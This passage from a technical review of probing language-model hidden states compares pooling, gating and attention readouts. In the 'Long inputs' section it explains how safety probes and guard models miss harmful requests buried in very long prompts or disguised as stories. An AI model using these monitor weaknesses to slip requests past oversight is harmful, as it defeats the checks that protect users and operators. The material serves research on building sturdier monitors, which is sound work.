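All three probes did much worse on ToxicChat when trained on WildGuardMix instead. The score fell by 20.2 points with pooling, 15.7 with the gate and 11.6 with attention. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the drop, because the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell. That area fell from 0.812 to 0.565 with pooling and from 0.898 to 0.798 with attention. The two datasets may also differ in what they label toxic.

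### Comparison with simpler readouts

| Readout or model | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 93.06 | 91.54 | 46.45 |
| Classifier on next-token scores (MULI) | 86.50 | 93.19 | 64.05 |
| Best probe on one layer | 95.23 | 95.94 | 82.20 |
| Gate over all layers | 95.05 | 94.42 | 84.58 |
| Attention over all layers | 95.15 | 95.39 | 87.68 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa Large | 94.30 | 90.38 | 84.16 |
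| Fine-tuned DeBERTa V3 Large | 95.34 | 95.99 | 87.65 |

MULI, an earlier method, trains a classifier on the model's scores for the first token of its reply, so it uses only the final token and the last layer. On Emotion, it did worse than every other trained readout in the table.

The figures for prompting, single-layer probes and fine-tuned models come directly from Di Palma and colleagues. Meyoyan and Del Corro reprint them with several mistakes. They swap the prompting scores for SST-2 and IMDB, swap DeBERTa with RoBERTa on SST-2, and list some of the 8B model's scores under the 3B model. In their table, the attention probe leads DeBERTa by 5 points on SST-2, but with the correct scores it trails by 0.6.

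For sentiment, reading every layer did not improve on the best single layer. Small gaps on IMDB and SST-2 are weak evidence, since the two teams report different numbers of texts for those datasets. The attention probe's 5.5-point lead on Emotion is about five standard errors, so it is probably real.

### Better places to read, or more weights?

The attention probe has nearly 400 times as many weights as the gate, so its lead could come from its size rather than from reading more of the grid. The gate can only reweight hidden states, yet it achieves 83% of the attention probe's gain on Emotion and 63% on ToxicChat. This suggests most of the gain comes from where the probe reads. But with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the gate achieves only 21% of the attention probe's gain, so the source of the gain depends on the model.

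Meyoyan and Del Corro also varied the size of the attention probe from 18 million to 283 million weights. The F1 score on ToxicChat stayed between 82.8 and 84.5, with no steady trend, so weights beyond 18 million don't seem to help. But even the smallest version has about 190 times as many weights as the gate. It can also combine tokens such as "not" and "good" into new features, and the comparison doesn't show how much that ability contributes.

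The pooling baseline was also weak, which makes the gate look better. On Emotion, pooling over all layers scored 13 points less than the best single-layer probe, which pooled the tokens at layer 1. This is possibly because a plain average gives the most influence to the layers with the longest vectors, usually the late ones, while the labels of these tweets are easiest to read from early layers. Results for pooling and the gate also varied widely with the learning rate, so poor training may have lowered pooling's score. Some of the gate's 15-point gain over pooling therefore probably comes from fixing a problem that a single-layer probe doesn't have. The gate beats the best single-layer probe by only 2.4 points, or about two standard errors.

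Training the gate on one layer at a time would separate the effect of weighting tokens from the effect of combining layers. *Attention probes*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a similar experiment on two small Gemma models. The probe gives token i the score q·h_i + p·i, where the learned number p can favour early or late tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A probe can use several such heads in parallel.

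The probe mostly beat mean pooling with eight heads, but its results were mixed with one. On a group of datasets where the final token did better than the mean, the eight-head probe was not clearly better than the final token, although it could have reproduced that readout by putting all its weight on the final token. Training a more flexible readout doesn't always find the best available solution. Overall, learned token weights did about as well as the better of the two simple methods, which is useful when the better method isn't known in advance.

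### What do the layer weights show?

Meyoyan and Del Corro plotted how much weight the gate gave each layer on ToxicChat. For toxic prompts that the probe classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28. For harmless ones, most of it went to layers 27 and 28, with a little on the embeddings. They conclude that safety features are distributed across the network's layers.

The formula would spread weight across layers even if the task information were confined to one depth. Because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest. With 29 layers, no layer can receive more than 7.4 / (7.4 + 28), or about 21%, of the total weight.

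A layer can also get a high weight without containing information about the label. Suppose layer A's vector is the single number 1 for toxic prompts and −1 for harmless ones, while layer B's is always 0. With w = 1, A's score is 0.76 or −0.76 and B's is 0. B then gets 32% of the weight for toxic prompts and 68% for harmless ones, only because A's score changes with the label.

The effect of a weight also depends on the length of the vector it multiplies, so 3% of a very long vector can matter more than 20% of a short one. Neighbouring layers hold much the same information, so moving weight from one to the next may change almost nothing.

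*DDxBasis* (2026), which works with medical images, trains a classifier at each of 12 layers and learns how much weight to give each classifier's output. On one dataset, the learned weights favored the middle layers, with layers 5 to 9 each getting 13% to 19% of the weight and layers 1 to 4 at most 2%. But the learned weights did not beat an equal-weight sum on any of the five datasets.

Retraining the probe without some layers is a better test of whether they matter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) did this with linear probes that detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the probes performed worse as they used fewer layers. This is evidence that using several layers helps with that task, but it doesn't show where the model stores the feature.

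### Do several layers beat the best one?

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) reports much larger gains from combining layers. Its Cayley-Encoder averages the tokens at each layer into one vector and connects each layer to four others in a network. It repeatedly updates each layer's vector using its neighbours' vectors, then pools the results. On five classification tasks with four frozen models, it beat the last layer by an average of 33 percentage points and the best single layer by 25.

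Those baselines are too weak for the gains to mean much. With Llama 3 8B, the best single layer scored 38.4% on Emotion, whereas Di Palma and colleagues got 86.85% from one layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, probably because the usual MTEB procedure trains its classifiers on only a few examples per class. The Cayley-Encoder also beat a fairer baseline, a small neural network trained on the last layer, by about 8 points on average over the 20 combinations of model and task. That lead might shrink if the network were trained on the best layer instead.

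A weighted sum of the layers, with one fixed weight learned per layer, scored lower than the best single layer in all 20 combinations. Putting all the weight on that layer would have matched its score, so the lower scores come from the training or evaluation, not from a limit on what a weighted sum can express.

When Ulanovski and colleagues gave the Cayley-Encoder every token at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, instead of one average per layer, accuracy on Emotion rose from 69.6% to 89.7%. It rose from 83.3% to 86.4% on the sentiment of lines of poetry and barely changed on three other tasks. These are single runs, but the 20-point gain on Emotion is unlikely to be luck, and it is consistent with the gate's advantage over pooling on the same kind of tweets.

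A few layers may be enough. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, choose layers one at a time. Their method fits a linear regression to each layer and keeps the best. It then looks for the layer that explains most of the remaining error, with a penalty for layers that resemble those already chosen. They tested it on ModernBERT, a 22-layer relative of BERT, with a dataset of requests to a digital assistant:

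| Layers used | Accuracy | Time to select layers |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.1% | – |
| Four random layers | 93.9% | – |
| Four layers with the best single-layer probes | 94.6% | 840 seconds |
| Four layers chosen by the regression method | 94.5% | 5 seconds |

Four random layers achieved 96% of the selected layers' gain over the last layer. Careful selection added little, perhaps because four random layers usually include at least one good one. In a separate comparison, a learned combination of all 22 layers scored 93.9%, no better than the 94.2% from four layers.

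Combining layers also helps when one stored vector has to serve many tasks. *LLM-based Embeddings* found that a small set of strong layers was less sensitive to the choice of task than any single layer.

### Long inputs

With a linear probe, averaging the token vectors and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token first, which also shows which tokens raised the score.

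Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can dilute the signal from a harmful request, whichever layer the probe reads. Suppose the probe scores ten tokens of the request at 5 each and every other token at −1, and a positive average triggers an alarm. In a 20-token prompt the average is 2 and the probe catches the request, but in a 100-token prompt the average is −0.4 and the probe misses it.

Learned token weights can also be spread too thinly in long texts. For one token to get half the total weight among n tokens, its score must exceed the others' by ln(n − 1). That gap is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 13.7 for 900,000, and training a probe on short texts does not require so large a gap. In the scoring gate, tanh limits the gap to 2, so one token can get half the weight only in a text of at most eight tokens.

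Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all the training prompts were short. To test long prompts, they placed requests before, after or between large collections of code, making prompts of up to about a million tokens.

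| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest single token for each head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The window method takes an attention-weighted average of the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example above, the ten harmful tokens would give 5 regardless of the prompt's length.

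Taking a maximum has the opposite risk, because a longer text has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 500-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens smooths out isolated high scores, which may be why the window method raised fewer false alarms than the single-token maximum. A 20-head version of the single-token method raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

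Training on long prompts also solved the problem for the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither remedy deals with disguised requests. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, about twice the share that a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

Separate guard models, which screen requests before the main model answers, have a similar weakness. *LongGuard* (2026) measured attention from the token that produces the verdict in six of these models. The share going to the harmful passage shrank as the harmless text around it grew. When the experiment repeated the harmful passage as the input grew, its share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone doesn't cause the decline.

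### What does a probe cost to run?

Meyoyan and Del Corro timed 2,000 ToxicChat prompts, one at a time, with a reply of a single token:

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring gate | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (780 million parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
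| After WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The attention probe needs about 1% as many arithmetic operations as the language model, yet it made each run 52% longer. The extra time probably comes from running 30 small modules, each with its own overhead. The delay would matter less with a normal reply, since the probe runs once on the prompt and the model then generates many tokens. Model size doesn't fully explain the guard models' times, as the smallest one took 62 ms, more than twice as long as the larger Llama.

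Linear probes require even less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

These savings apply only when the language model has to process the text anyway. If classification is the only task, a shortened model such as SentriLlama can stop at an early layer, while a probe on all layers requires running the whole model.

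A larger model can also handle the cases that are hard for a probe. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

### Choosing a readout on validation data

The best readout varies with the label, the model and the length of the texts, so it has to be chosen by experiment. The following procedure starts with the simplest readouts and adds one kind of complexity at a time, so that each gain has a known cause.

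1. Split the labelled texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping copies and excerpts of the same text together. The validation texts should resemble those the probe will meet in use, including in length. Kramár and colleagues validated on short prompts only, which could not reveal how badly the mean fails on long ones.
2. Store the hidden states, standardize every dimension using the training set, and leave the opening marker out of any average.
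3. At every layer, train one logistic regression on the mean and another on the final token, tuning the penalty on large weights each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, this makes 66 readouts.
4. Treat readouts within about one standard error of the best validation score as tied. At 90% accuracy on 2,000 texts, that is 0.7 points. Among the tied readouts, take the earliest layer if the model can stop there.
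5. At that layer, try max pooling and learned token weights, with several random starts for each. Keep the more complex probe only if it clearly classifies more of the same validation texts correctly. In the Gemini experiments, picking the best of 100 random starts typically lowered the error measure by 0.003, while the best probe design beat the mean by 0.039.
6. Add a few other layers, and then all of them, without changing how the probe combines tokens. Reading from a point inside a layer, as Odonnat and colleagues recommend, is also worth trying.
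7. If the texts vary in length, insert short relevant passages into long irrelevant texts and count the misses. If they increase with length, try the highest-scoring window, and count false alarms on long harmless texts as well.
8. Set the threshold on the validation data according to what each kind of error costs. For Gemini, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.
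9. Run the chosen readout on the test set once. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) applies the same rule to the choice of language model, picking the one with the highest validation accuracy without looking at test results.

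## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model?

A probe's accuracy depends on the hidden states it reads and on what it learns from labelled examples. A flexible probe can learn a task from any vectors that identify the words, and even a simple probe can rely on words that happen to correlate with the label. On some tasks, a classifier that sees only word counts comes within a few points of the probe or beats it. Researchers have proposed several corrections, but they correct for different things, so no single number measures how much the model contributes.

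### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the matching control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Love" might always count as an adverb, for example. The model can't have learned these tags from text, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

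selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed the first layer of ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

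The large network has about 1.07 million weights and the linear probe about 46,000. The extra weights added 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The gain on random tags shows that the network could have memorized the real tags, but not that it did. A probe that can memorize may still rely on information from the model, so selectivity doesn't measure how many percentage points of accuracy the model contributes.

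Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, while selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is slightly more accurate because it gives easier access to word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech. The same could be true of current models, since Rizwan and colleagues found token identity easiest to read in the earliest layers. However, the rise in selectivity comes entirely from a 6.0-point fall in accuracy on the random tags. This is evidence that words are harder to memorize from the second layer, but not that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

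### What random labels can't test

The control score depends on the model as well as the probe, because random tags are easier to learn when the model makes word identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that adds a trained prompt to the model's input. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe learned the least by itself.

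A probe can use memorized word tags on the test set because words recur, but a review normally appears only once. If a researcher shuffles the labels between reviews, even a very large probe should therefore score at chance on new ones. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the emotion probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, where chance is 10%. Subtracting this score from the score with real labels gives little more information than the real-label score alone.

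*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks as random labels on inputs and treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong for sentiment, because a probe that only recognizes "awful" would also have high selectivity.

A control is more useful if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a step-by-step solution will lead to the right answer. States from early in the solution succeed more often, so a probe might predict success from a state's position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that only position still helps predict the label. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.263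 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a probe's accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The receiver doesn't start with the probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to convey it.

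The online code covers that cost indirectly. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Suppose a researcher sends the labels of 1,000 positive and negative reviews in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. With hidden states from layer A, each label in the last three blocks takes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 bits, respectively. With layer B, each takes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 bits.

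Layer A: 100 + 50 + 80 + 180 = 410 bits

Layer B: 100 + 90 + 140 + 180 = 510 bits

The probes do equally well on the last block, so a comparison of final scores might show no difference. Layer B has the longer description because its probe needed more examples to reach that score.

Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights directly and removes hidden units that aren't worth their cost. The two methods gave similar results. The table shows the online code for ELMo, in thousands of bits:

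| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, presumably because a word's random tag never depends on context, while its real tag can. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb. Of ten probe designs tested at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter description length. Description length also ranked layer 1 ahead of layer 2 with every random seed, whereas the ranking by accuracy changed from seed to seed.

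Part of the gap between real and random tags comes from the tags themselves rather than from ELMo. One word's random tag doesn't help predict another's, so random tags take many bits to send no matter what the vectors contain. Comparing the same labels across layers or models avoids this problem.

A learning curve gives similar information with less work. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe trained on 80 examples per emotion scored 58.7%, and one trained on 320 scored 63.6%. Word counts reached only 54.6% with the full training set, so the emotions could be learned from far fewer examples with the model's vectors. But neither method can distinguish understanding from reliance on a giveaway word, because a giveaway word would also take few examples to learn and have a short description.

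### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating I(T; R), the mutual information between a label T and a vector R. If H_q(T | R) is the probe's expected loss on new data, then

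H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. A better probe lowers it and estimates the information more accurately, so deliberately using a weak probe only underestimates the information. Pimentel and colleagues also see nothing wrong with memorization, since learning words is part of knowing a language. A lookup table gets the best possible score on the control task, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that memorize badly.

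A control function changes the probe's input instead of using random labels. It replaces each BERT vector with a fixed vector for the same word, and the gain is the resulting increase in loss. For English parts of speech, the gain was 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty about the tags. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it was 0.55 bits, or 12.2%.

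The estimated gain for parts of speech was slightly negative in six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested. The true gain can't be negative, because a BERT vector also determines which word it came from. They attribute the negative estimates to limited training data. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best, so even a thorough search for the strongest probe measured how easy the information was to extract.

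Their argument implies that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They accept this conclusion and recommend studying instead how easily the information can be extracted, which is what description length and usable information are meant to measure.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task. They rewrite the loss as

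H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

and point out that it can be low because I is high or because KL is low. But KL can't fall below zero, so a low loss on new data always requires high mutual information. Their point matters more when comparing two layers, because a difference in loss could come from either term.

Zhu and Rudzicz also derive nearly identical error terms for the gain and for selectivity measured by loss. Their experiments support this similarity less strongly than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, so one ranking explains less than 3% of the variation in the other. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated just as weakly.

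*Pareto Probing* (2020) plots the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity instead of choosing a single probe. If one layer's curve is higher throughout, that layer is easier to read at every level of complexity tested. If two layers' curves cross, which layer is easier to read depends on how complex a probe the researcher allows.

### What can a classifier do without the trained model?

Beating random guessing is a low bar, because the words alone may predict the label. Stronger baselines remove one part of the model at a time:

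| Baseline | What the classifier can use | What a clear lead over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The words in the text | Pretrained word vectors or context help |
| Layer 0 | Pretrained word vectors | Context helps |
| Untrained layers on trained embeddings | Word vectors and a random mixture of the context | Training the layers helps |

Probes can score well even on untrained layers. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes for parts of speech scored 91.3% on layer 0, 95.7% on one random layer and 97.8% on one trained layer. The random layer therefore accounted for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the trained layer gained over layer 0. For labelling phrases, it accounted for only 1.7 of 10.5 points.

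*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to BERT, including its probes for IMDB sentiment, using 100 random copies that keep the trained embeddings. With many copies, we can tell whether the gap between the trained model and the random ones is larger than the differences among the random ones. In one test, on spatial information, the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the gap was statistically clear, reaching about 25 standard deviations by the final layers.

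Training also has a clear effect in recent language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for interpretable features in small groups of dimensions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the features scored 0.608 in a fully random Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.801 in the trained model. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.679 in the random model and 0.844 in the trained one.

Word counts are the simplest baseline to compute, and sometimes the strongest. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma-3-12B, word counts from the responses scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. Most of what these probes detected was therefore also available from the wording.

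*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text baseline. This rule is sensible for claims that a model computes something beyond its input, but a probe's failure to meet it doesn't show that the model lacks the information. If a single word determines the label, a probe may be unable to beat a word counter even when the model represents the label perfectly well.

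Another baseline is a probe on a different model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* looks for prompts that trigger an unusual kind of response in a 70-billion-parameter model. A probe on that model scored 0.866, where chance is 0.5. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which never gave such responses, scored 0.72. The small model could detect that the prompts were ambiguous, so about 0.22 of the large model's 0.366 margin over chance may come from the prompts. The rest isn't necessarily specific to the unusual behaviour, because a larger model may represent prompts in more detail.

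### Yes-or-no questions in seven languages

Whether a probe beats word counts can depend on the language. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) trained classifiers to separate yes-or-no questions from those that ask who, what or when. Their probes were small neural networks trained on averaged hidden states from Glot500, a multilingual model related to BERT. The baselines were a linear classifier and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, both trained on counts of word pieces, with rarer pieces given more weight.

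| Language | Word counts, linear | Word counts, XGBoost | Best probe | Probe's layer (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.9% | 97.4% | 85.7% | 2 |
| English | 83.6% | 80.9% | 97.3% | 5 |
| Finnish | 84.5% | 87.2% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Indonesian | 67.3% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 6 |
| Japanese | 64.1% | 64.1% | 82.6% | 10 |
| Korean | 66.3% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 9 |
| Russian | 86.4% | 77.2% | 97.3% | 11 |

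Arabic often marks yes-or-no questions with the particle "hal", which a classifier that only counts words can easily learn. In English, word order matters more. "Did she know who left?" and "Who did she know left?" contain the same words, but only the first is a yes-or-no question. In Japanese, yes-or-no questions and questions with words like "who" can both end in the particle "ka".

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 77 Arabic and 110 English questions. If those are the sizes, XGBoost beats the Arabic probe by nine questions, or about 2.7 standard errors, and the linear classifier beats it by four, or about one standard error. The probe's lead in English is more secure, at 15 questions, or about 3.6 standard errors.

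The English result still doesn't prove that context made the difference. Glot500 already had similar vectors for related words, while the word counter had to learn each word's weight from a small training set. A probe at layer 0 would separate the two explanations.

Kokot and Poelman also report selectivity, which is the probe's lead in accuracy over a shuffled-label control, divided by the control's accuracy. The English probe's selectivity is 0.95, almost exactly what 97.3% accuracy gives if the control scores 50%. The Arabic probe's selectivity of 0.20 implies that its control scored about 71%, but a shuffled-label control should score about 50% on a balanced test set. One type of question may have been more common in the Arabic test set, and the control probe may have mostly guessed that type.

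### Picking the best of many probes

Even a fair baseline can't correct a score that was partly luck. Suppose a probe has learned nothing and guesses between two equally common labels. Its expected accuracy is 50%, but a researcher who tries many such probes and reports the best will get a higher number. If the probes' errors are independent, the expected best scores are:

| Number of probes tried | Best score on 100 test texts | Best score on 2,000 test texts |
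|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 32 (one per layer) | 60% | 52% |
| 2,304 (layers × poolings × classifiers) | 67% | 54% |

Choosing the best probe on separate validation data prevents this. The probe that scored 67% by chance on that data would average 50% on the test texts.

The last row matches the number of readouts that Di Palma and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B. If every readout were truly 95% accurate, the best score on their 1,821 SST-2 test sentences would be up to about 1.8 points too high. Real readouts make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation, but the inflation could still exceed pooling's 0.7-point lead over the final token.

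*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing the layer on test data inflates scores for models of brain recordings. Choosing it on validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed to beat the output then scored below it. The bias always favours the middle layers, because the best score in a search that includes the last layer can't be lower than the last layer's own score. A real lead remained in 11 comparisons. The largest, 0.202, also appeared in an untrained copy of the model, so it came from the architecture rather than from training.

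The bias is usually smaller for language models with larger test sets. *Character Information in Language Models* found a bias of at most 1.9 points. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), scores were lower on the test set than on the validation set for 9 of 12 models. The average difference was 4.3% of the score, and the ranking of model families didn't change.

With little data, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training portion. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared it with ordinary cross-validation, found differences of 0.005 and −0.026, and concluded that tuning didn't inflate its results. But the ordinary cross-validation used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best-scoring number, so the comparison is a weak test of selection bias.

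### Do emotion probes work with other prompts and texts?

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained logistic regressions on the final token with several prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the same collection of hashtag-labelled tweets that Di Palma and colleagues used:

| Prompt | Best accuracy | Best layers | Last layer |
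|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 57% | Between 3 and 7 | 54% |
| Short instruction to identify the emotion | 81% | 25–27 | 79% |
| Longer instruction with the same purpose | 58% | 5–9 | 56% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 78% | 24–26 | 75% |

Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that the prompt explains why some researchers found emotion in early layers and others in middle ones. When the model is about to name the emotion, the later layers need to keep that information. This is plausible for the final token, but it can't explain Di Palma and colleagues' best emotion score, which came from pooling all the words after the first layer.

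The longer instruction complicates the explanation, because it did hardly better than no instruction. The same thing happened on a set of event descriptions, where the best scores were 73%, 81%, 73% and 82%, in the order of the table. Asking for the emotion is apparently not enough to raise accuracy much. The extra words may have changed what the model was about to write next, but the experiment doesn't test this.

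On a dialogue dataset, the 8B model's probes scored 100% from the middle layers onward, while the 1B model's probes never passed 71%. A perfect score on real conversations is suspicious, and parts of the same conversations may have appeared in both training and test data.

The test of transfer between datasets used a direction for each emotion, computed from pairs of texts, one with the emotion and one without. It measured how often the text with the emotion scored higher along that direction, where chance is 50%. Directions from texts written by a language model worked about as well on other datasets as those datasets' own directions. On tweets, they were 86% accurate for anger and 76% for surprise, compared with 86.5% and 68% for the tweets' own directions.

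This is good evidence that the directions capture something common to the datasets, but it doesn't show that a complete probe would transfer. The test is easier than ordinary classification because it needs no threshold, it compares only two texts at a time, and each score comes from the layer that did best on the test pairs. The toxicity readouts of Meyoyan and Del Corro, which had to classify single prompts, did much worse on a new dataset.

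### Can theory replace the choice of probe?

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a family of probes from a symmetry. They prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible linear map connects the last-layer hidden states of two models if the models give identical next-token scores for every input. Because the models behave identically, a property that is readable in one should be readable in the other. A family of probes should therefore still contain an equivalent probe after any such change of coordinates, including a shift.

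They also require the probes to be simple, meaning that all of them are weighted sums of the same finite set of functions. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both conditions. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree-2 probes also use products of pairs of dimensions, and could solve the earlier two-number example, where a linear probe fails.

For 4,096-dimensional states, a full degree-2 probe has about 8.4 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear one. Lee and Kondor therefore use a restricted version that adds a product of two weighted sums to a linear probe. In Pythia models, it beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a task that required comparing tokens.

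This gives researchers a principled order in which to try probes, but it doesn't determine how complex a probe should be. The proof of the symmetry covers only the last layer, not the middle layers that most probing studies recommend. The result also depends on the definition of simplicity. Small neural networks of a fixed size also keep their form under a change of coordinates, and the theorem excludes them only because adding two together gives a larger network.

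Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, build linear probes without training them to classify. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and assumed that a hidden state is a sum of parts, each combining a word with its role:

h ≈ W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. Zhang and McCoy fitted these vectors, along with W and b, to reproduce the hidden states of a frozen model. They then inverted the formula to get probe weights for each role. On the closing full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, these constructed probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones.

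This makes it harder to argue that the trained probes succeeded by learning the task themselves. The fit had to reproduce the hidden states rather than find whatever clue best predicted a label, and it used the same word vectors for subjects and objects. It still relied on labels, because Zhang and McCoy supplied every sentence's words and roles. Their sentences also followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs. Sentiment has no ready-made set of words and roles, so constructing a sentiment probe would first require a hypothesis about how the model combines the opinions in a text.

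## Does the model use the features that probes find?

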